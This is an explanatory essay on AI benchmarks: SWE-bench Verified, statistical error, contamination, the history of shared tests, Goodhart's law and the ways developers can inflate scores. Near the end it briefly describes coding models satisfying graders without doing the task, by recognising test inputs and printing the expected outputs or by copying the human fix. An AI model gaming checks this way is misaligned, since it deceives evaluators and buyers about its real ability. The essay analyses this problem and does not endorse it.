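# Do shared AI benchmarks stabilise the industry, or invite gaming?

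## What an AI benchmark is, and three things "stability" could mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and buyers, investors and governments use the scores to decide what to buy, fund or regulate. The practice took hold in speech research in the 1980s and has since spread to most of what AI models do. Some people argue that agreed tests make the AI industry more stable. Others argue that when everyone relies on a test, developers will optimise for the test itself, until the scores mislead the people who trusted them. "Stable" can mean at least three things in this argument, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

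### How a benchmark works

SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can repair software, has all the usual parts of a benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, built it with the researchers behind an earlier test, SWE-bench.

The benchmark has 500 tasks. Each began as a real bug report or similar request on one of 12 open-source projects written in Python, and a human programmer has already fixed the problem. In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes when someone gives it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code. It has no access to the human fix or to the project's own tests, which grade its work. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. The rest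 passed both times, so they show whether the model has broken something that used to work. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

"Verified" refers to a clean-up in which OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of these tasks. Reviewers had flagged 61.1% of the 1,699 for tests that might reject a correct repair. One such test required a warning message whose exact wording was not in the bug report.

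A model on its own only produces text, so someone has to connect it to the code. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings with which a model runs on a benchmark. The evaluator is whoever runs the test, which may be the developer, an independent firm or a government institute. The independent research group Epoch AI describes its harness in *SWE-bench Verified*. It consists of a short prompt, a command line, some editing tools, a limit on how much text the model may read and write, and a sealed environment with no internet access. Epoch AI also deletes each project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix.

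Choices like these can change scores a great deal. On a 300-task version of SWE-bench, the older model GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one, according to OpenAI. Evaluators also do not always run the same tasks. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because the others do not run reliably on its machines, though it expects these omissions to change results very little. Developers have reported scores on 477 and on 489 tasks.

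A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark score. The SWE-bench team keeps one, with a view in which every model runs in the same bare harness. Even there, the team warns that results from different versions of the harness may not be comparable.

### What a two-point lead is worth

Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, a score of 80%. With a different 500 tasks of the same kind, the score would have come out a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. On that assumption, the standard error of a score s on n pass-or-fail tasks is

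SE = √(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

If a rival model scores 82%, its standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard error of the gap between the two models is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The rival's lead is smaller than that. By this calculation, the rival would need to be almost five points ahead before anyone could rule out luck at the usual 95% level.

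That overstates the error, because both models took the same test and will have found many of the same tasks easy or hard. Miller therefore recommends comparing them task by task. Suppose they disagree on 50 tasks, with the rival alone solving 30 and the first model alone solving 20. The error on the gap falls to about 1.4 points, but a two-point lead is still not statistically significant. It would be significant only if the models disagreed on about two dozen tasks or fewer. An outsider with only the two published percentages cannot make this calculation.

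The standard error of 1.8 points is probably also too low because it assumes that the tasks were drawn at random. SWE-bench tasks come from only 12 projects, and tasks from the same project are likely to resemble one another, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 independent tasks would. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error, though the factor may differ for code.

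Part of the error arises because the same model scores differently from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, ten times for each configuration. Within a configuration, the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The 1.8-point figure for a single run already includes this variation, which should not be added again. Averaging several runs would reduce it, but would not reduce the error from the choice of tasks. The models tested scored roughly 16% to 64%, well below today's best, and stronger models may vary less.

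Hardware, by contrast, does add further variation to scores. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran one model with the same harness on machines with tighter or looser resource limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest set-ups. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by about 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Few benchmark papers give readers the means to apply such advice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

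### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

A precise score can still mislead if test questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of public code, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it.

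A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. For instance, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* records that developers began moving to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, as models neared the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread among the top five models' scores with the statistical error on 60 language benchmarks, and classed 29 as highly saturated. That count depends on a generous allowance for error, because the paper replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so that 500 tasks count as about 22. Without this adjustment, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although their order from most to least saturated changed little. Saturation of a good test may also mean that models have mastered the skill it measures.

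Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but a high score is much less clearly evidence of general logical reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias, is a worse case. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which tests rank models alike, and accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for a new commercial model.

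### Who uses the scores

Developers use benchmarks during training to see whether a change has helped, and afterwards to advertise. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores play a central part in marketing. OpenAI also used SWE-bench in its scheme for tracking dangerous abilities.

Buyers use scores to draw up a shortlist. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 19 people in research, product development and policy, and found that a low score could rule a model out but a high one did not guarantee its adoption. Akhtar and colleagues list investment among the decisions that scores shape, though they do not measure the effect. Journalists quote scores as news of progress, and Aspen Digital has written a primer to help them and policymakers read such claims critically.

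Benchmark scores can have legal weight for regulators. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as a "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and benchmarks are among the tools for judging that. Governments also use benchmarks to track foreign rivals. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

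### Three claims about stability

The most modest claim is that benchmarks settle disputes about which methods and models are better. To do this, a benchmark has to become a yardstick, a measure that rivals accept as a common basis for comparison. Evidence for this claim would include rivals reporting the same tests under comparable conditions, researchers dropping the methods that lost, and outsiders getting the developer's number when they rerun a test. In one case, CAISI reproduced the result DeepSeek had reported on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. Further evidence would be rank stability, which means that models keep the same order when a new test of the same kind replaces the old one.

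The claim would be undermined if leads were smaller than the margin of error, if developers each chose their own tests, or if disputes moved from which model is better to which test should decide. The claim looks weak for safety, because Desai and colleagues found that tests of the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. Two developers could therefore each point to a test on which their own model is safer.

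A separate claim is that benchmarks reduce uncertainty for outsiders who must buy, invest or regulate. Agreement among developers is not enough to support this, since they might all accept a ranking on Python bugs that doesn't help a hospital choose a model. The scores must predict something the outsider cares about, such as performance on the buyer's own work or harm after release, and people must choose better with the scores than without them. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, already calls for benchmarks for high-impact capabilities to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Poor predictions would count against the claim, and so would buyers who look at the scores and then run their own trials anyway. Buyers' confidence alone is not evidence for the claim, because a buyer who trusts a contaminated benchmark feels less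 uncertain but is more likely to be wrong.

The boldest claim is that benchmarks reduce the danger of reckless racing, in which rivals skip precautions for fear of falling behind. The argument is that a company or government that can see where its competitors stand does not have to assume the worst about them. Evidence for this would have to come from what companies do, such as delaying a release or keeping a safety check because a shared benchmark showed there was no need to hurry. Hurried releases or shorter safety testing after a rival took first place would count against it, though timing alone would prove little, since developers hurry for many reasons. Even accurate scores do not guarantee calm, because an eight-month lead might reassure officials in the country that is ahead and alarm those in the country behind.

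### The opposing worry

Critics of shared tests start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people are rewarded for doing well on it. Their worry has two parts, which need different evidence.

Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. A developer might train a model on leaked answers, or tune it to quirks of the grading. Gamed scores overstate the model's ability, so the model should score lower on new tasks of the same kind.

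The other is steering, the influence of a measured goal on what developers build, whether or not anyone games it. Aspen Digital compares it to teachers who "teach to the test", and points out that steering can be useful. A benchmark for modelling protein structures inspired AlphaFold, an AI system that greatly improved such modelling. But steering can do harm even without gaming. If all developers focus on fixing Python bugs, their models may really get better at it, while abilities that no popular test covers get less attention. Testing the models on new Python bugs would not reveal the problem, because they would do well on those too.

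## The case that agreed tests settle disputes and reduce uncertainty

The case for shared tests draws on the history of speech recognition, where researchers adopted them after funders lost faith in the field. In a letter published in 1969, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, likened most speech-recognition researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a pioneer of the field, the linguist Mark Liberman traces today's benchmarks back to that letter.

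Pierce complained that the researchers did not build on one another's results. Each team made an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and the next team learned nothing from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Pierce had already chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and Liberman judges that the letter did even more damage. Most American companies and universities stayed out of speech recognition or retreated to easy versions of it, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary.

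IBM was an exception. Fred Jelinek, who joined in 1972, had his group run competing algorithms on the same data and score them by a fixed, automatic rule. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, and extended the idea to competing research groups. Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, Texas Instruments and the speech company Dragon Systems took part in a DARPA workshop on the programme in March 1987, where performance tests were high on the agenda.

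Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method. As the statistician David Donoho describes it in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), competitors use the same public training data to build systems for the same task. A referee then runs each system on test data that no competitor has seen, and computes the score automatically. Shared data makes the results comparable, hidden test data stops a team from passing off memorised answers as skill, and automatic scoring prevents a persuasive presentation from affecting the score.

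The arrangement was unpopular at first. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that many government agencies still doubted the technology could work, regardless of the measurements, and that researchers complained they were back in first grade. Yet research groups were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories took part without any DARPA money. Their participation is good evidence that the tests had become a yardstick, because DARPA had no financial hold over them.

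The tests also gave funders a reason to be patient. Donoho reports Liberman's summary of the experience, which is that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. If the error starts at E₀, the floor is F and the gap between them shrinks by a fraction r each year, then after t years

E(t) = F + (E₀ − F)(1 − r)^t

Suppose a speech recognition system gets 40% of words wrong, the lowest achievable error rate is 5%, and the gap between the two shrinks by a tenth each year. The first year's gain is only 3.5 points, which would look unimpressive in a demonstration, but after seven years the error rate is down to about 22%. Liberman argues that proof of such gradual progress justified steady funding for decades, and that speech recognition and machine translation became useful without any major breakthrough.

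Donoho goes further and claims that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically. His examples include translation, fingerprint recognition and text retrieval. The claim is hard to test because data and computing power grew enormously over the same decades, and funders tend to choose tasks that have clear right answers. The method also doesn't guarantee success. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which every competitor's model did poorly at predicting how young people's lives would turn out.

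### Why quarrelling researchers accept a score

Before benchmarks, AI researchers had no agreed way to settle disputes. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe rival camps in the decades after the field's founding workshop in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to imitate human thinking. John McCarthy favoured formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple parts. Frank Rosenblatt built networks modelled loosely on brain cells. The camps disagreed about what made a theory good, so one camp's success gave the others no reason to change their minds.

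Funders were no better placed to judge. According to a DARPA-commissioned history cited by Koch and Peterson, programme managers without technical expertise assessed projects partly by the presenters' body language and nervousness. Researchers had an understanding not to embarrass one another in front of the managers.

Koch and Peterson describe two ways a field can reach consensus. In what they call organic evaluation, researchers read, cite, copy or ignore each other's work, weighing many qualities, and agreement may take years. Formal evaluation relies on a central organiser, a standard procedure and one or a few measures that everyone can read immediately. Most sciences use both. Organic evaluation had failed to produce agreement in AI, and DARPA's benchmarks gave the field another way to reach it, though Koch and Peterson think the drawback was that the field narrowed to a single approach.

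In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) suggests that shared benchmarks had a calming effect because engineers can agree that one system made fewer errors without agreeing about the nature of language or intelligence. They can set that question aside and work on improving the score. Campolo also thinks that researchers get a sense of orderly progress as each top score is steadily replaced by the next, and that they preserve it by making a harder test when an old one is saturated. He presents these ideas as hypotheses, and adds that the culture seems to work best when researchers accept a single benchmark as relevant. Test results cannot explain why they chose that benchmark.

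This account draws on the historian Theodore Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), which argues that experts usually adopt strict numerical rules because outsiders distrust them, not because they find numbers naturally appealing. As Campolo recounts, engineers in the US Army Corps of Engineers took up cost-benefit analysis to neutralise political pressure. Orr and Kang apply the same idea to AI. With shared tests, funders no longer had to take AI engineers' word for their progress, and the engineers knew what they had to achieve to keep their funding.

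Porter's thesis explains why rivals might accept a test, but not whether the test is good. People who distrust one another may accept a crude number because neither side can manipulate it. The case for agreed tests must therefore also explain what the number measures.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score is a fair estimate of how a model will do on new data from the same source if the test data played no part in building the model, are independent random draws from that source and are plentiful enough. Looser versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. Any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, each with its own evidence. In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, the scores showed which models did best, but could not by themselves show that life outcomes are unpredictable, because the sample might have been too small or the data might have left out something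 important.

A common test can settle which of two speech recognisers makes fewer errors on a certain kind of recording, though not which rests on the better theory of language. For an engineer or a funder, the error count may be all that matters.

### Why buyers might want a common test

A buyer of AI models faces much the same problem as DARPA's managers. The seller knows more about the product than the buyer, and a promise of quality is weak evidence when the seller of a poor product can make the same promise. The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

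Suppose half the models on offer are good and worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, while half are poor and worth $40,000. A good model costs $80,000 to supply and a poor one costs $30,000. Every seller claims to have a good model. The hospital cannot tell which claims are true, so it will pay no more than the average value, $70,000. Sellers of good models would lose money at that price, so they withdraw. Once the hospital realises that only poor models remain, it will pay no more than $40,000. It never gets a good model, although it would have paid enough to cover the cost of one.

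A test that every good model passes and every poor model fails would bring the sellers of good models back, because they could prove their claims. The hospital would pay up to $100,000 for a model that passes, and the seller would profit at any price above $80,000.

The test does not have to be perfect. If 90% of good models pass and 20% of poor ones do, the share of good models among those that pass is

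0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

A model that passes is then worth about $89,000 to the hospital on average, still more than it costs to supply a good one. But if sellers of poor models learn to game the test and 60% of their models pass, the share of good models among those that pass falls to 60% and the average value to $76,000, so sellers of good models withdraw again. With these figures, good models stay on the market only if no more than 45% of poor models pass.

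The calculation also shows why advocates want a common test. If every seller chooses its own test, nearly all will find one they pass. The hospital then learns almost nothing and goes back to offering $70,000.

A seller's own test results can be a poor guide to how well a product works on other data. In the 1960s, several American laboratories were working on machines that read handwriting, and each had tested its method only on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected letters and digits from 50 people and tried the published methods on them. Orr and Kang report that one method scored 78.4% in its inventors' tests but only 19.6% on the shared data. The new handwriting may have been harder to read, so the inventors were not necessarily dishonest, but a buyer who relied on the higher figure would have been badly disappointed.

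Computer buyers were asking for standard tests at about the same time. Campolo describes how the Auerbach Corporation, a consultancy, published reports comparing expensive new machines on standard tasks. Database makers later formed a council to run tests of their own. According to Campolo, computer buyers used the results mainly to justify their spending. That fits Porter's thesis, but it is weaker evidence that the tests helped anyone choose well, because a manager may want a number only to defend a purchase.

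The hospital example rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the hospital has no other way to judge quality, but many AI models are cheap to try, and a seller can offer a guarantee or rely on its reputation. The second is that the test measures what the hospital needs.

That second assumption failed in the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. A team reached the target in 2009, and there was no doubt about who had won. Yet Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, even though it had set the test itself. Orr and Kang note that the company did not think the extra accuracy was worth the engineering. By then Netflix had also moved into streaming, and data on what people watched had become more useful to it than their ratings.

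### What advocates say now

Organisations that make benchmarks still rely on these arguments. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, says its performance tests have accompanied a more than 50-fold improvement in AI training speed since 2018. After it launched a test of how long a language model takes to train, speeds nearly tripled within five months. Chipmakers had strong reasons to build faster machines anyway, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement the tests caused. These figures also measure progress more than stability. MLCommons wants to use tests to improve safety in the same way.

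The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, makes a more direct case that benchmarks reduce uncertainty. In *Benchmarks Matter*, its advice to the US government, the foundation argues that benchmarks establish the "ground truth" about what models can do and shape investment, government purchasing and trade policy. It recommends a central government office to track and interpret benchmarks and report on them to policymakers. Neither organisation is neutral, since both would benefit if governments and companies relied more heavily on benchmarks.

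The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is a more ambivalent supporter. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test data locked away, because people who see their scores repeatedly can fit their models to the quirks of the test. Researchers instead put the data on the internet and competed on it for years. In theory, this should have ruined the tests, but the field made real progress. Part of Hardt's work tries to explain this by studying when model rankings hold up even though exact scores do not. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers today's tests fundamentally broken, though fixable.

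### Competing on safety

Some advocates hope shared tests could also make developers compete on safety. A developer that spends months making a model safer has trouble proving it, and a rival that skipped the work can make the same promises. With an agreed safety test, the careful developer could show customers and regulators that its model is safer, and the rival would have a reason to catch up.

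*Race to the Top*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, makes a broader case for such tests. It argues that they would show which lines of safety research were working and give auditors and regulators something definite to check. They would also give researchers, particularly in China, a professional reason to work on safety, because a good result on a recognised benchmark helps a career. The essay warns that good safety benchmarks will not appear fast enough by default, and urges safety researchers and governance specialists to start building them.

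The plan works only if developers have to do safety work to raise their safety scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested that condition in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with a single measure of general capability derived from ordinary benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

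The later result from Desai and colleagues on the bias test BBQ fits this pattern.

A safety score can be accurate even if it rises with general capability. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes when someone asks it about medicines, which benefits its users. But developers already have strong commercial reasons to make their models more capable, so such a score adds no new pressure to be careful. In terms of the hospital example, careless developers would pass the test almost as often as careful ones. Ren and colleagues want safety research to pursue goals that are separable from general capability. Until popular safety tests meet that standard, the case for a race to the top depends on benchmarks that the field still has to build.

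### When the test defeats the leaders

A test that calms disputes can also weaken whoever is already in charge, as two of the best-known benchmark results did.

According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability. Researchers wrote rules for grammar and logic by hand, and many of them looked down on counting. Liberman recalls a student quoting one of his professors in an AI laboratory, who said that anyone who needed to count higher than one had made a mistake. DARPA introduced its first speech benchmark in 1987, and Quanta Magazine reports that the most advanced AI methods could not outperform the supposedly "dumb" statistical ones. By the early 1990s, the best speech recognisers were statistical.

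The tests ended the dispute, but opinion changed more slowly than the scores, over years of repeated results and personal contact. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore says that he first heard Jelinek explain the statistical approach in 1984 and was sure it could not be useful. About five years later he began meeting Jelinek often at DARPA's workshops and other events, and he and much of his field gradually came to accept it. The student in Liberman's story, Kenneth Church, became a leading advocate of statistical methods. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), he recalls that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but had become the norm a decade later.

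Accounts differ on whether the 1987 result also unsettled the industry. Quanta Magazine writes that it helped bring on an "AI winter", when funding and interest dried up. Koch and Peterson instead attribute the winter to the failure of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, and say that DARPA turned to benchmarks in response. Their account fits speech research better. Wayne's programme brought money back into the field, and Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

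The other upheaval came in 2012, in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network called AlexNet failed to put the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of the images. The second-best entry failed on 26.2%, a gap too large to be explained by margins of error.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that neural networks carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that people broadly understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the field's shift from 2013, the year after AlexNet's win. Supporters of neural networks also founded their own major conference in 2013.

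Both results support the claim that a shared test can settle a dispute. They are more convincing because outsiders won, which would have been unlikely if the incumbents had controlled the test. But the results left anyone who had built a career or a company on the losing approach less secure. An investor in 2012 could see more clearly which method worked, while a firm that had spent years on the older methods suddenly had an uncertain future.

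A contest also compares only the methods that people enter. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) points to later work showing that a quite different kind of system, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's jump in accuracy. Nobody entered such a system in 2012. Donoho suspects that if someone had, it might have attracted the wave of hiring and investment that went to neural networks.

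## The case that agreed tests will be gamed

AlexNet won an academic contest when few customers or investors followed benchmark scores. Today a good score helps sell a model. Critics argue that a test can work well for years and then become misleading once so much money depends on it. Their argument begins with a remark about monetary policy.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure money, and each bank tended to target the measure that had followed incomes, and therefore inflation, most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst failures seemed to be in the targeted measures. The economist Charles Goodhart called the British experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*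 (1984).

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something. In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He says it often holds because people change their behaviour to meet a target, and because the authorities who set the target may tolerate manipulation so they can report a success.

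Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell added that the indicator will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples closely resembles a contaminated AI benchmark. In a school programme in Texarkana, contractors earned more if their pupils' test scores rose, and an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

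The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined official audits of British universities. Taken literally, it is too strong. Speech researchers targeted the error rate for decades, and speech recognition really did improve. Campbell's version fits this history better because he treats corruption as a matter of degree that depends on how much people use the number.

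### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together as Goodhart's law. The simplest, which they call regressional, can occur without bad behaviour. Any inexact measure of ability includes some luck, so the model at the top of a leaderboard is probably both good and lucky, and will usually do a little worse on a new test.

In the extremal kind, a measure works in the ordinary range and fails outside it, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm. Suppose 5% of the tasks on a coding test have faulty graders that reject correct repairs. A higher score between 40% and 90% indicates a better programmer, but a model can score above 95% only by producing the exact answers that the faulty graders accept, perhaps because it saw them in training.

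A causal failure occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an automatic judge may learn to favour long ones. A developer who trains a model to score well with that judge may then get longer answers that are no better.

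In the adversarial kind, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect the reward. An AI developer does something similar if it trains a model on test questions because buyers pay for high scores.

The damage from gaming depends on the size of the rare, extreme errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. A buyer who picks the top scorer will still get a good model if every model's score is within two points of its true ability. But if a few models score 20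 points too high because they memorised the answers, they will crowd the top of the leaderboard, where buyers look first.

### How to raise a score without raising ability

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and random noise. A developer can game a test by adding bias or by exploiting the noise. Averaging repeated runs removes much of the noise but not the bias, because a model that has memorised an answer will get it right every time.

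The most direct way to game a test is to train on its questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports audits that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and training data. In another check, GPT-4, an older model, could fill in hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, 57% of the time, well above chance. Neither result proves intent, since developers train on so much web text that they can pick up test questions by accident. A developer that wants to cheat can train on reworded copies, which a search for matching text may miss. Outsiders can rarely run such a search because the leading developers keep their training data secret.

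Training a model on many tasks of the same type as those in the test, without using any actual test questions, is a grey area. The gain is real if the model gets better at all such tasks, but if it only learns the format of the test, the gain may vanish when the format changes. Campbell noted in the 1970s that people were still debating whether teachers should be allowed to do the same with pupils.

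Many leaderboards combine several tasks, so cheating takes more work. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 tasks, the typical model would need 13 if the leaderboard ranked models by average score, and 22 if it ranked them by the average share of rivals they beat on each task. Ranking by average score is easier to game because one huge score can make up for several poor ones, while under the other rule a huge win counts no more than a narrow one. The calculation assumes that training on a task puts the model first on that task and does not affect the others.

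A developer can also test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, following a normal distribution. If x is measured in standard deviations from their average, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a score falls below x, then the best score will on average be

∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0

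standard deviations above the average. The factor of 27 is there because any version might come first, and Φ(x)²⁶ is the chance that the other 26 all score lower.

The gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between the best and worst of ten runs imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 2 points. The best of 27 runs, at about two standard deviations above the average, would therefore overstate a model's score by roughly 1.4 to 4 points, which can be a substantial lead. If a rival's model is truly better by one standard deviation but the rival tests and publishes only one version, the developer with 27 versions would still come out ahead about four times in five. The first few attempts help most, since five versions give an average bonus of about 1.2 standard deviations and 100 give only 2.5. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and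 Chen, 2026) cites studies showing that developers can manipulate leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, by choosing which models to enter.

Choosing which benchmarks to report works in much the same way. If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, each will probably win about ten by luck. Each developer can then publish only its wins and appear to be ahead. The people who build a test can also bias it, even by accident. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard knowledge test, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Those five models therefore start at a disadvantage to any newcomer, even one that is no better.

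Developers that run their own tests also choose the harness, and GPT-4's tenfold jump on SWE-bench shows how much that choice can change a score. A better harness may reveal real ability, and customers benefit if they can use it too, but tuning the harness is a form of gaming if it helps only on the test. A high score can also depend on how much the developer spends. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, and a customer with an ordinary budget should not expect the same performance.

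Finally, a model can satisfy the grader without doing the task. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the grades without teaching anyone anything. A coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. It might also copy the human fix from a project's later history, if the evaluator has not deleted it. The developer may not intend this, because a model rewarded for passing tests can discover such shortcuts during training. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a grader actively, but called it plausible that later ones would.

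### What determines how much of a score is empty

A simple model helps illustrate when gaming matters most, though its numbers are not estimates of what real companies do. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses a related model, in which a benchmark designer decides how much each test item counts and a laboratory then decides where to put its effort.

Suppose a developer puts effort e into making its model better and effort g into raising the score without making the model better. Each unit of either adds one point to the score, and each point brings in b in sales or investment. The developer's profit is

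b(e + g) − e²/(2a) − kg²/2

where a is the developer's ability and k is how costly it finds gaming. The squares mean that each extra point costs more than the last. The developer keeps going until the next point would cost as much as it brings in. At that stage e/a = b and kg = b, so it chooses

e = ab and g = b/k

For a developer with a = 1, the empty share of the score is g/(e + g) = 1/(1 + k). This is half the score when k = 1, and rises to 80% if gaming is easier, with k = 0.25.

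The stakes, b, do not appear in this formula. If each point becomes twice as valuable, the developer does twice as much real work and twice as much gaming. Buyers get a better model, but its score overstates its ability by twice as many points. Making gaming harder reduces the empty share and leaves the real work unchanged.

The result changes if gaming has a start-up cost, such as hiring people to write close copies of the test questions, because higher stakes can then push an honest developer into gaming. Before that cost, gaming adds b²/(2k) to the developer's profit. With k = 1 and a start-up cost of 2, a developer facing stakes of b = 1 would gain only 0.5 from gaming, so it stays honest. At b = 3 it would gain 4.5, so it games the test, and half of its score then comes from gaming.

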